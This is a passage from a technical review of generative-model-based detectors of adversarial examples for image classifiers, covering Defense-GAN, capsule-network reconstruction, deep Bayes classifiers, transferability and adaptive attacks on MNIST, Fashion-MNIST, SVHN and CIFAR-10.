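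This test uses the classifier's sensitivity to amplify the residual. It requires no retraining and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, but it no longer measures only how well the image fits the training data. Feature squeezing can also detect attacks by comparing the classifier's predictions for an image and a simplified version of it, and it uses no generative model. A good result from comparing predictions is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the distribution of the data.

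Alibi Detect's *Adversarial VAE detection on MNIST*, a demonstration from a library for detecting unusual inputs, goes further in this direction. Its VAE is trained to produce images that the classifier treats the same way as the originals. The training code gives no weight to the usual VAE objective, so nothing directly requires the output to look like the input or the codes to follow a simple distribution. The network therefore learns what matters to the classifier rather than how the data are distributed. The demonstration reports that the detector easily separated clean and attacked digits, but it used only five of each.

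### Defense-GAN's search for the nearest image

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) is closer to a pure test of a generative model. It trains a GAN on clean images, without labels or attacks. For each input x, it searches for the nearest generated image G(z) and flags x if the smallest reconstruction error it finds exceeds a threshold. The generator never receives x, so it cannot simply copy the noise as an autoencoder might. It can reproduce the noise only if some code z generates an image that contains it.

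The search starts from several random codes and improves each one by gradient descent. It needs several starts because any one descent can get stuck at a code that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. If this happens with a clean image of a shoe, the large reconstruction error causes a false alarm even though the generator could have produced the shoe.

Samangouei and colleagues tested detection on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against FGSM attacks computed on a substitute classifier. Their ROC curves improved with more gradient steps and especially with more random starts. They conclude, in agreement with the calculation above, that the method is effective with many steps and many starts, but that very small perturbations are hard to detect at low false positive rates.

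Their other results give the accuracy of a classifier that receives G(z) instead of the attacked image. The table shows this accuracy for the same pair of classifiers as in the detection test.

| FGSM budget (ε) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 93.1% | 51.3% |

Reconstruction works best at small budgets, where detection is hardest, so the two complement each other, as in MagNet. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is low at ε = 0.3 partly because the perturbation is large enough to make the clothes difficult even for people to recognise.

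When the search was used to clean attacked MNIST images, accuracy rose with the number of steps up to a point, then fell because the search began to fit some of the adversarial noise. Samangouei and colleagues warn that the numbers of steps and starts may be difficult to tune without knowledge of the attack. This weakens the claim that such a defence needs no information about attacks, even though the GAN learns only from clean images. The search is also slow, since 200 steps from each of 10 starts, a common setting in their experiments, adds up to 2,000 steps of gradient descent per image.

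Samangouei et al. compared Defense-GAN with MagNet using FGSM examples transferred from substitute classifiers at ε = 0.3. On MNIST, accuracy was 88 to 94% with Defense-GAN and 46 to 76% with MagNet. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 37 to 61% with Defense-GAN and 30 to 55% with MagNet. MagNet's accuracy here is far below the 99% that Meng and Chen report. The attacks differ, and Meng and Chen also count rejected images as correct, so the comparison does not show which method detects attacks better. Other researchers later attacked both defences using knowledge of how each one works.

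### Reconstructing the predicted class

MagNet's autoencoders and Defense-GAN's generator reconstruct an image without using a class label. The class-conditional test introduced earlier reconstructs the image as a member of the predicted class, so a wrong prediction can produce a large reconstruction error even if the perturbation is small.

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) developed this idea with capsule networks. The top layer of a capsule network, or CapsNet, has one group of neurons, called a capsule, for each class. A capsule's activity shows whether its class is present, and its individual values, called pose parameters, describe how the particular example looks. A reconstruction network turns these values back into an image.

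During training, the reconstruction network receives the pose parameters of the correct class, with those of all other classes set to zero. It learns to minimise the distance between its output and the original image while the classifier learns to assign the right label. During detection, it receives the pose parameters of the predicted class. For example, when an attack made the classifier label a 6 as a 1, the reconstruction looked more like a 1 than the input did.

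The reconstruction network is trained jointly with the classifier and receives only the classifier's features, so it is not an independent generative model. An attack that changes these features also changes the reconstruction, which helps detect attacks by an oblivious attacker.

Frosst and colleagues tested this detector on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean validation errors. It detected FGSM examples generated on a separate convolutional network, including those that did not change the label. Against BIM examples generated on the protected model, it worked to some degree for every architecture they tried on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only for the capsule network on SVHN. They report these results mainly as curves over perturbation size.

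### Results on three datasets

Qin and colleagues, who include all three of DARCCC's authors, extended this work with more attacks and exact undetected rates. They compared three architectures with the same number of parameters and similar accuracy:

- CapsNet rebuilds the image from the capsule of the predicted class.
- CNN+CR is an ordinary convolutional network whose second-to-last layer has a group of neurons for each class. It rebuilds the image from the group for the predicted class.
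- CNN+R rebuilds the image from all neurons in that layer.

The reconstruction network is always the same, with two hidden layers of 512 and 1,024 neurons. On clean test images, the classifiers' error rates were 0.6 to 0.7% on MNIST, 9.3 to 9.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 9.3 to 10.7% on SVHN. CNN+R does not isolate the predicted class, but it still depends on the classifier because it uses the layer that determines the prediction.

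The table gives the undetected rates for untargeted attacks that ignore the detector, again at a 5% false positive rate on clean validation images.

| Dataset | Attack | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | CW | 19% | 28% | 63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CW | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| SVHN | PGD | 68% | 89% | 92% |
| SVHN | CW | 94% | 90% | 95% |

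On MNIST, the detectors catch every PGD attack, whether or not they isolate the predicted class. They do much worse on the other datasets. PGD fooled CapsNet on 87% of Fashion-MNIST images and 99% of SVHN images, and CapsNet's detector caught about 41% of the successful attacks on Fashion-MNIST and 31% on SVHN.

CW fooled CapsNet on every image in all three datasets. The detector detected 81% of these images on MNIST, 32% on Fashion-MNIST and only 6% on SVHN. Since it also flags about 5% of clean images, it is hardly better than chance against CW on SVHN. This is to be expected, since CW keeps the perturbation as small as possible.

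Isolating the predicted class helps most against CW on MNIST, where CNN+CR has an undetected rate of 28%, compared with 63% for CNN+R. On SVHN, the two networks differ by at most five percentage points. CapsNet does not always perform better than the convolutional networks, although Qin and colleagues state in their abstract that it does. It has the highest undetected rate of the three for PGD on Fashion-MNIST, and CNN+CR does slightly better than it against CW on SVHN.

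Targeted attacks were less successful. Under targeted PGD, the undetected rate for CapsNet was 0% on MNIST, 10% on Fashion-MNIST and 46% on SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST, much of this improvement comes from the classifier, because only 55% of the images received the label the attacker wanted.

They also tested the detectors on Corrupted MNIST, a set of digits that people can still read easily despite changes such as blur, fog and added lines. CapsNet mislabeled 12.1% of the images with Gaussian noise and 92% of those with low contrast, and its detector caught all of these errors. In contrast, 49.4% of the low-contrast images both fooled CNN+R and passed its detector.

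The undetected rate does not show how many correctly labelled images the detectors also flagged, so a detector that rejected every corrupted image would have an undetected rate of zero. The same problem arose with PixelCNN and harmless noise.

### An attack that also reduces the reconstruction error

Frosst and colleagues created an adaptive version of BIM that tries to keep the reconstruction error small, and Qin and colleagues developed a similar attack based on PGD. Each round of this "reconstructive attack" has two steps. The attacker first changes the perturbation to increase the classifier's loss:

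δ ← clip[δ + cβ · sign(∇ L(x + δ, y))]

The attacker then changes it to bring the image closer to its reconstruction:

δ ← clip[δ − c(1 − β) · sign(∇ ‖R(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖)]

Here c is the step size, and the constant β sets the balance between fooling the classifier and passing the detector. Qin and colleagues chose β separately for each model and dataset to make the attack as strong as possible. For targeted attacks, they found that alternating between these steps worked better than minimising a single weighted sum. The table shows the undetected rates for the untargeted version.

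| Dataset | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37.9% | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.5% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The attacker's knowledge of the detector makes the greatest difference on MNIST, where none of the ordinary PGD examples went undetected. On SVHN, the detectors catch almost none of the adaptive examples. A detector that does better against oblivious attacks can also do worse against adaptive ones. On MNIST, CNN+CR had a much lower undetected rate than CNN+R under the ordinary CW attack, but a higher one under the adaptive attack.

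Qin and colleagues emphasise that the reconstructive attack fools the classifier less often than ordinary PGD does. This is clearest for targeted attacks on the MNIST CapsNet, where the success rate fell from 86% to 51%. On the other two datasets, avoiding detection lowered the attack's success rate against CapsNet by at most about two percentage points.

The attack was much weaker when the attacker had to compute it on a substitute model with the same architecture. On MNIST, 2.4% of these images fooled CapsNet and passed its detector, compared with 24.9% for CNN+CR and 8.9% for CNN+R.

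### Do the surviving images still count as attacks?

Qin and colleagues argue that many images that pass CapsNet's detector should not count as failures. When they used the reconstructive attack to turn SVHN digits into zeros, many of the results looked like zeros, and the detector is arguably right to accept those images. The attacks on the two convolutional networks rarely produced images like these.

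The pattern of successful attacks supports their argument. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on CapsNet could turn ankle boots only into sandals or sneakers, while shirts often became T-shirts, pullovers, dresses or coats. Success against the convolutional networks depended much less on how similar the two classes look. The CapsNet attacks resemble the on-manifold adversarial examples found by Stutz and colleagues, which also required a visible change to the object.

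This argument is weaker when the attack has a large budget. In DARCCC, the images that came to resemble the target class were changed in 100 steps of 0.01 each, enough to turn any pixel from black to white. An attack with that budget can draw a new digit. The SVHN images that Qin and colleagues show are stronger evidence, because no pixel changed by more than 25/255, or about 0.1.

They support the claim with randomly chosen examples but do not report how people labelled the images. We therefore cannot tell how much of the 97.5% undetected rate on SVHN comes from images whose correct label really changed. In an earlier preprint, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the surviving images are ordinary adversarial examples.

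### A separately trained class-conditional GAN

The detector of Wang and colleagues also uses the predicted class, but its generative model learns separately from the classifier. It is an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, whose generator receives a class label c as well as a random code z. Besides the discriminator score described earlier, it provides a class-conditional reconstruction error:

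min over z: ‖x − G(z | ĉ)‖²

where ĉ is again the label from the classifier under attack. The classifier contributes only this label, so this is a better test of an independent generative model than the capsule network.

The table shows the average detection rate at false positive rates below 20%, the same measure used in the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues. Random guessing would score 10% on this measure.

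| Detection score | MNIST, CW | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 76% | 81% | 9–13% | 10% |
| Discriminator | 96–99% | 93% | 94–95% | 91% |
| Both | 96–98% | 95% | 90–91% | 81% |

Reconstruction error detects adversarial examples fairly well on MNIST but no better than chance on CIFAR-10. Adding it to the discriminator score slightly improves detection of FGSM on MNIST and worsens every result on CIFAR-10. It is also slower to compute than the discriminator score, because finding the best code for an MNIST image takes about 300 steps of gradient descent, while the discriminator processes each image once.

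Detection failed on CIFAR-10 because the generator reconstructed clean images of animals and vehicles poorly, though it had reconstructed clean digits accurately. If a clean picture of a dog already has a large residual, the additional error from a small perturbation or a wrong label is hard to detect.

A related experiment supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues used Defense-GAN to try to recover the correct labels of CW images that their detector had caught. This worked for about 92% of the MNIST images but only 21% of the CIFAR-10 images. Replacing the generator with pix2pix, a model that translates one image into another, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to about 85%. A better generator might therefore also improve detection, although this experiment did not measure that. Later researchers have used diffusion models for reconstruction.

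The tests used only clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A class-conditional detector would probably also flag many clean images that the classifier mislabels, because their reconstructions would be poor for the same reason as those of adversarial examples. Flagging these errors may be useful, but an alarm would not necessarily indicate an attack.

### Why performance falls after MNIST

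The comparison between datasets is confounded because Qin and colleagues allowed PGD to change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST but only 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Fashion-MNIST images are the same size as MNIST images, and the networks for both datasets have the same architecture. The rise in CapsNet's undetected rate from 0% to 51% could therefore come from the smaller perturbations, the more varied images or both. A test on MNIST at ε = 0.1 would help separate these explanations.

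The budget cannot explain the further rise to 68% on SVHN, since it is the same as for Fashion-MNIST. Qin and colleagues attribute the rise to the use of Euclidean distance between pixels as a measure of visual similarity, which is less meaningful for larger colour images. Making every pixel of an SVHN image brighter by 0.1 changes it by a distance of 5.5, as much as the largest perturbation PGD may use, but a person would see only a difference in lighting. Slightly different colours or a slightly misplaced digit in the reconstruction can also produce a larger distance than an attack does.

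Backgrounds make the problem worse because the reconstruction network has to rebuild the whole image from a description of one object. This is reasonable for a digit on blank paper, but Qin and colleagues call it "misguided" for photographs that also contain other objects. Their point is about ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but it probably also applies to SVHN, where the background is a coloured wall and often includes parts of neighbouring digits. The pose parameters of a 5 are unlikely to record the colour of the wall or the edge of the next digit.

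These errors affect clean images too, so they raise the threshold. A perturbation can add to the residual and still leave it below the threshold, as in the example at the start of this section. Qin and colleagues suggest using a better measure of similarity. Their preprint gives CIFAR-10 as an example of a dataset where pixel distance does not match similarity of content. The published version tests a CapsNet with a deeper reconstruction network on CIFAR-10, where isolating the predicted class still reduced the undetected rate. It reports these results only as curves for the reconstructive attack.

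Another response is to measure reconstruction error inside the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder on each of several hidden layers, using the features of clean images. They argue that each layer can amplify small differences, so a perturbation that is almost invisible in the pixels may be obvious by the last layers. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, FGSM examples often stood out in the early layers, whereas DeepFool and CW examples became distinct only near the end of the network.

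The version that learned only from clean data was still much less reliable against attacks with small perturbations. For one network on CIFAR-10, its detection score out of 100 was 98 for BIM and 94 for PGD, but 65 for DeepFool and 68 for CW. Training the final detector on attack examples raised the DeepFool score to 91 and the CW score to 98. The autoencoders' outputs therefore contained useful information about these attacks that the detector could not fully use without training on attack examples.

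By contrast, Wang and colleagues found the features near the classifier's output less useful, as in their example of cats labelled as dogs. The two groups used different detectors and attack settings, so their results do not show which layer is best in general. Both detectors depend on the classifier they are supposed to check, because they use its hidden features instead of pixels.

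## Whether attacks on a classifier transfer to a generative model

Some of the defences described so far, such as the class-conditional discriminator of Wang and colleagues and MagNet's randomly chosen autoencoders, work only if attacks fail to transfer. Between two classifiers, transfer simply means that the second one also gives a wrong label. A generative model g has other outputs too, so an attack computed on a classifier f can transfer to it in three ways:

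- When g serves as a generative classifier, it also picks a wrong class.
- g gives the attacked image a normal density score.
- g encodes the image as a member of another class and reconstructs it as one.

### Which kinds of transfer defeat a detector

Suppose the generative model g has learned the distribution of cat and frog pictures. For clean images, the log-density of an image together with its true class, log p(x, y), averages −1,000 nats with a standard deviation of 20, so a threshold at −1,033 flags about 5% of them. Suppose also that an attack has made the classifier f label three cat pictures as frogs.

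| Perturbation | log p(x′, cat) | log p(x′, frog) | Label from g | Density test | Test with f's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | −1,110 | −1,100 | frog | flagged | flagged |
| Light | −1,010 | −1,050 | cat | passes | flagged |
| Well aimed | −1,020 | −1,010 | frog | passes | passes |

The density test applies a threshold to log p(x′), which here almost equals the larger of the two joint log-densities. The test that uses f's label applies a threshold to log p(x′, frog).

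Used as a classifier, g mislabels the heavily perturbed picture as "frog", with odds of e¹⁰ to 1. This does not help the attacker, because the picture is far less probable than clean ones under either class. The light perturbation does not change g's label, but it is small enough for the picture to pass the density test. An attack can therefore get a normal density score without exploiting any weakness of g. Only the well-aimed perturbation both changes g's label and passes the density test.

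An attack that changes the reconstruction can be easier to detect. If g reconstructs a picture of a 7 as a 0, the reconstruction error is large, and a threshold on it should catch the attack. Defences that classify the reconstruction are more vulnerable. Purification would give the label 0, and MagNet's comparison of predictions would show no difference if f had also labelled the attacked image 0.

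### Transfer between ordinary classifiers

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many ways of fooling one classifier also fool another. For each image, they looked for a large set of mutually perpendicular perturbations that all fool the first classifier. A perturbation along the gradient raises the loss the most. If every perturbation in the set has to achieve at least a share α of that increase, and the loss is roughly linear, the largest possible set contains

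k = ⌊1/α²⌋

perturbations, up to the number of pixels. If a fifth of the full effect is enough to change the label, for example, there are 25 of them.

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, about 44 such perturbations per image fooled the first network, and about 25 of those also fooled the second. Each perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 5, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.18. Random combinations of these perturbations, rescaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time.

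Convolutional networks shared far fewer perturbations. Only about two of the roughly 15 perpendicular perturbations per image transferred, though random combinations still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, attacks transfer between classifiers because the classifiers' decision boundaries are close together. Their attack had to move an MNIST image by 1.64 on average to cross one network's boundary, and another network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first in the same direction. An attack that moves the image slightly further than necessary to fool the first network will therefore usually fool both, but one that stops just past the first boundary may fool only the first.

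All the models in these experiments were ordinary classifiers. A density threshold has a different kind of boundary, one that encloses the training data, so we can't infer anything about it from these distances.

### Classifiers built from generative models

To compare the two kinds of model directly, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built what they call "deep Bayes" classifiers. Such a classifier learns the joint distribution of images and labels and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

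p(y | x) = p(x, y) / Σ_c p(x, c)

The model is a VAE, so computing p(x, y) exactly would require summing over every possible code z. Li and colleagues instead draw K = 10 codes from the encoder for each class and use the estimate

log p(x, y) ≈ log [(1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ | x, y)]

The class with the highest value becomes the label. They built seven versions, which differ in how they factorise the joint distribution.

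| Model | p(x, z, y) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y∣z) p(x∣z, y) | generative |
| GFY | p(y) p(z∣y) p(x∣z, y) | generative |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y∣z) p(x∣z) | generative |
| GBY | p(y) p(z∣y) p(x∣z) | generative |
| DFX | p(x) p(z∣x) p(y∣z, x) | discriminative |
| DBX | p(x) p(z∣x) p(y∣z) | discriminative |
| DFZ | p(z) p(x∣z) p(y∣z, x) | mostly discriminative |

In the four models whose names start with G, the label depends on how well each class explains the image. In DFX and DBX, p(x) cancels out of Bayes' rule, so they behave like ordinary classifiers with a random hidden layer. DFZ models the image, but its labelling network also receives the image directly. The letter B in a name means the image and the label are connected only through the code z, which acts as a bottleneck.

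Li and colleagues propose three detection rules:

- Marginal detection flags x if −log p(x) exceeds a threshold. This is the density test from the example above.
- Logit detection flags x if −log p(x, ŷ) exceeds a threshold for the predicted class ŷ.
- Divergence detection compares the predicted class probabilities with the average probabilities for clean images of the predicted class, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It catches predictions that are unusually uncertain or unusually confident, and it also works with a discriminative classifier.

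The thresholds were chosen to flag 5% of clean training images, so the false positive rate on new images may be slightly higher. The density in these models depends mainly on the squared distance between the image and the decoder's output. Marginal and logit detection therefore resemble a threshold on reconstruction error and, like it, should be weak at detecting small perturbations.

The experiments used MNIST and "CIFAR-binary", which contains only the planes and frogs from CIFAR-10. The generative classifiers labelled 89 to 92% of clean CIFAR-binary images correctly, compared with 95 to 96% for the other three models. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, GFZ and GFY were right less than half the time.

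### Transfer between the two kinds on MNIST

Li and colleagues attacked each model with PGD at ε = 0.3 and tested the successful adversarial examples on the other models. The table shows the percentage that also fooled four of these models. The last column gives the percentage of successful attacks that GFZ's logit detection flagged.

| Attacked model | Fools GFZ | Fools GBY | Fools DFX | Fools DBX | Flagged by GFZ |
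|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | – | 79% | 46% | 46% | 95% |
| GFY | 66% | 71% | 34% | 35% | 95% |
| GBY | 76% | – | 43% | 44% | 94% |
| GBZ | 36% | 38% | 17% | 24% | 89% |
| DFX | 34% | 38% | – | 72% | 99.8% |
| DFZ | 32% | 35% | 99% | 71% | 99% |
| DBX | 4% | 6% | 5% | – | 97% |

Nearly all attacks on the discriminative classifier DFZ also fool DFX, but only about a third fool the generative classifiers. Li and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer relatively well between generative classifiers but not between generative and discriminative ones, and that the two kinds have very different decision boundaries.

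The results support a weaker version of this claim. A third is a substantial share, and transfer was higher with the momentum iterative method (MIM). Of the MIM adversarial examples crafted against DFX and DFZ, 42 to 48% fooled each generative classifier. In the other direction, 57 to 68% of those crafted against GFZ, GFY and GBY fooled each discriminative classifier.

Transfer also depends on more than the kind of model. Attacks on DBX hardly transfer to any model, including the other discriminative ones. They had the same budget as the other attacks but rarely fooled the generative classifiers, so the size of the budget alone cannot explain why attacks on DFX and DFZ succeed. The direction of the perturbations must matter too, which suggests that the two kinds of model share some weaknesses.

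According to Li and colleagues, the generative classifiers detected more than 95% of all transferred attacks on MNIST. This is true for MIM, but the detection rate for PGD was as low as 89% for some pairs of models. The rate was at least 98.7% for attacks made against DFX and DFZ, the cases closest to detecting attacks on a separate classifier. Much of this success is probably due to the large perturbation budget, since the generative classifiers detected nearly all attacks at ε = 0.3, transferred or not.

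Poor transfer also allows a simpler test, which flags an image whenever f and g disagree about its label. If f is DFX and g is GFZ, this test would catch at least 66% of the successful PGD attacks, because GFZ labels those images correctly. Both models are right on more than 98% of clean images, so the test would flag at most 4% of them.

### Smaller budgets and colour images

On CIFAR-binary, Li and colleagues found the same pattern of transfer, but logit detection worked much worse than on MNIST. It still caught attacks on discriminative models considerably more often than attacks on generative ones.

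In another experiment, they trained an ordinary convolutional network to imitate each generative classifier's output probabilities, attacked the imitation with PGD at a range of budgets, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the original classifier. The ranges in the table cover the four generative classifiers.

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy of the imitation | Accuracy of the generative classifier | Successful attacks flagged by logit detection |
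|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 81–87% | 94–97% | 47–59% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 6–15% | 80–83% | 73–89% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0% | 51–55% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-binary | 0.05 | 32–42% | 84–92% | 5–11% |
| CIFAR-binary | 0.1 | 3–6% | 48–83% | 8–20% |
| CIFAR-binary | 0.2 | about 0% | 8–66% | 50–80% |

On MNIST, larger perturbations transfer more often but are also easier to detect, so few attacks both fool a generative classifier and pass its detector. For GFZ at ε = 0.2, about 17% of the images fool the classifier and a quarter of those pass the detector, so about 4% of all the images do both.

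On CIFAR-binary, attacks transfer but detection fails over a wide range of budgets. At ε = 0.05, which is above the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the detector flags successful attacks little more often than clean images. At ε = 0.1, GFZ mislabels 52% of the images and flags only 7.5% of those, so about 48% of attacks succeed undetected. Attacks on imitations of each classifier, trained only on the labels it returned, were no easier to detect at this budget, with 10 to 18% flagged.

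The imitations learned from the generative classifier's outputs, so attacks on them probably transfer to it better than attacks on an independent classifier would. This difference matters less for detection, which depends mostly on the size of the perturbation.

The CW attack, which detectors based on density and reconstruction error often miss, hardly transferred. At a medium setting of its constant c, it reduced the accuracy of the imitations to between 0 and 3%, but the generative classifiers still labelled 93 to 97% of the images correctly on both datasets. This fits the boundary distances that Tramèr and colleagues measured, since the attack stops once it crosses the boundary of the network it targets.

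A test that compares the labels of f and g would therefore catch most of these CW examples, although their densities are close to normal. But g is less accurate than f on clean images. Li and colleagues report an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 93.6% for VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, and 72.4% for a generative classifier based on PixelCNN++. These two must disagree on at least 21% of clean images, and the test would reject every image on which they disagree.

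### Attacks that change the reconstruction

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, tested whether small perturbations can change what a generative model reconstructs. They attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs. A VAE-GAN trains a VAE's decoder against a GAN's discriminator. Their example is a compression system that sends the short code z instead of the image. An attacker could alter a picture so slightly that the sender doesn't notice, but the receiver's decoder produces a different picture.

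Their attacks minimise a weighted sum of the size of the perturbation and one of three losses:

- The classifier attack adds a small classifier that reads the code z. It treats the encoder and this classifier as one network and looks for an image that the network assigns to the target class.
- The latent attack brings the code of the attacked image close to the code of an image from the target class.
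- The output attack uses the VAE's own training loss to make the reconstruction match that of an image from the target class.

The classifier attack comes closest to an oblivious attack, because it ignores the decoder. On MNIST, the added classifier was 98% accurate on clean digits, and the attack made it give the target label almost every time. Kos and colleagues then reconstructed the attacked images and classified the reconstructions. Averaged over all 90 pairs of original and target digits, the reconstruction changed class in about 52% of cases but became the target digit in only 22%. When the target was a 4, no reconstruction became a 4, and most looked like 5s.

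Kos and colleagues conclude that an adversarial example fools the added classifier more easily than it fools the generative model, even though the classifier uses the VAE-GAN's encoder. They suggest that the classifier is confidently wrong about some codes far from those of the training data, and that the decoder produces no plausible digit from those codes. An independent classifier shares no components with the generative model, so attacks on it would probably change the reconstruction even less often.

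The latent attack was much more effective. On MNIST, an average of 76% of the reconstructions became the target digit, although none did when the target was an 8. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 0.1 per pixel. Random noise of similar size did not noticeably change the reconstructions.

On SVHN, Kos and colleagues could not find a setting at which the classifier attack worked. The latent attack still turned about 51% of the reconstructions into the target digit, with perturbations of about 0.05 per pixel value, but it visibly changed some of the input images. Of the 12 attacked images shown in the paper with a target of 0, two look like zeros and two more look like both the original digit and a zero. The output attack worked about as well as the latent attack on MNIST but mostly failed on SVHN. About 5 of 100 SVHN reconstructions could pass for zeros, compared with 85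 for the latent attack.

None of these attacks is designed to keep the reconstruction close to the attacked image, so a threshold on reconstruction error should still catch many of them. But the latent attack shows that VAEs also have adversarial examples, and a defence that classifies reconstructions would mislabel them.

### Robustness or different weaknesses

Poor transfer could mean that generative models are hard to fool, or only that fooling them takes different perturbations. Attacking the generative classifier directly can distinguish these explanations. The table compares the generative classifiers' accuracy under attacks from the imitations with their accuracy under direct PGD attacks, which have full access to the classifier but ignore the detector.

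| Classifier | MNIST, ε = 0.3: direct | MNIST, ε = 0.3: transferred | CIFAR-binary, ε = 0.1: direct | CIFAR-binary, ε = 0.1: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 8% | 51% | 22% | 48% |
| GFY | 6% | 55% | 26% | 54% |
| GBY | 9% | 51% | 26% | 60% |
| GBZ | 33% | 55% | 67% | 83% |

Both explanations are partly right. The generative classifiers are harder to fool, but most of their apparent robustness to transferred attacks disappears when the attacker can use their gradients. The direct attacks reduced the accuracy of DFX and DFZ to zero. Logit detection did not make up for this on CIFAR-binary, where it flagged only 8 to 17% of the successful direct attacks at ε = 0.1.

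Adversarial examples for one model can fail to fool another even when both models are accurate and vulnerable to attack. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by constructing a variant of MNIST on which attacks do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier. An attack's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence of how robust the second model is.

The strongest evidence that generative classifiers can be robust comes from MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, classify a digit by finding which class's learned distribution best fits it. They tested the model with transferred attacks, several kinds of direct attack and a new attack designed to exploit its structure. They report state-of-the-art robustness under limits on the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean distance and the largest change to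 any pixel. Most successful attacks moved the digit strongly towards the point where a person would also find it ambiguous.

Li and colleagues also found that many successful CW attacks on their generative classifiers produced ambiguous digits, such as a 4 that resembled a 9. At a medium setting of c, logit detection flagged only 22 to 34% of these images, while divergence detection flagged 91 to 96%. Divergence detection caught them because CW stops where the two most probable classes are almost equally likely. These tests used a confidence parameter κ of 0, and an attacker could make the prediction look normal by choosing a higher value.

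Neither result shows that this robustness extends to photographs. Schott and colleagues' method needs thousands of random codes and tens of optimisation steps for every image and class, and Li and colleagues consider it much less scalable than their own. They attribute their own weak results on CIFAR-binary to measuring distance in pixels. When they trained generative classifiers on features from a middle layer of VGG16, logit detection flagged 95 to 97% of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, but only 26 to 32% for FGSM at the same budget. These features come from a discriminative network, so the result is weaker evidence about what a generative model can do alone.

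Li and colleagues also argue against using a separate generative model as a detector. Its features may differ greatly from the classifier's, so it could accept an image on the data manifold that the classifier mislabels, as in the experiment with concentric spheres. They prefer a single model that both classifies images and detects adversarial examples, because it accepts an image only if it fits the predicted class.

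This is a good argument against a density threshold on a separate model, but differences between the models are useful if g also supplies a label. The two labels would then usually differ on an image that exploits a mistake only f makes. A single model that both classifies and detects lacks this check, because in any region where it assigns a high density to the wrong class, it mislabels the image and also fails to detect the attack. The low detection rates for direct attacks on CIFAR-binary suggest that such regions are common in these models.

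## Experiments with attackers who know about the detector

Most of the results so far come from attacks on the classifier alone, so they cover only the images that standard attacks happen to produce. An attacker who knows about the detector can search anywhere within the perturbation budget for an image that fools the classifier and passes the detector. Experiments with such attackers test whether these images exist and whether the attackers can find them.

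The objective given earlier for a density threshold works for any detector score s(x′) that is higher for more suspicious inputs. With J(x′) again the classifier's margin for the true label and λ a weight, the attacker minimises

J(x′) + λ · s(x′)

within the budget. Only s changes from one detector to the next.

| Detector | Score s(x′) |
|---|---|
| Density threshold | −log p(x′) |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x′ − R(x′)‖ |
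| GAN discriminator | −log D(x′) |

Many attacks replace s(x′) with max(s(x′) − θ, 0), where θ is the detector's threshold. This term is zero once the image passes, so the attack does not make the image look more normal than necessary. The reconstructive attack of Qin and colleagues alternates between steps toward the same two goals.

A successful adaptive attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

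### A density threshold on PixelCNN

Uesato and colleagues ran the most direct test of a generative detector. They took a PixelCNN that averages 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and flagged every input that scored above 4.68, which gave a false positive rate of 1%. They then attacked a classifier with PGD at ε = 8, first ignoring the detector and then adding PixelCNN's negative log-likelihood to the objective. They also attacked the main defence in *PixelDefend*, which uses PixelCNN to purify inputs.

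| Defence | Measure | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 4.68 | adversarial examples detected | 99.7% | 0% |
| Purification | accuracy under attack | 75% | 10% |

The threshold is 1.66 bits per dimension above the average score. Over 3,072 values, that is about 5,100 bits, so an image at the threshold is about 2⁵¹⁰⁰ times less probable than a typical test image. The detector would accept an adversarial example that improbable, but the attack produced examples that PixelCNN scored as more probable than the natural images they came from. Lowering the threshold would therefore not fix the detector, because it would start to reject natural images before it rejected these adversarial examples.

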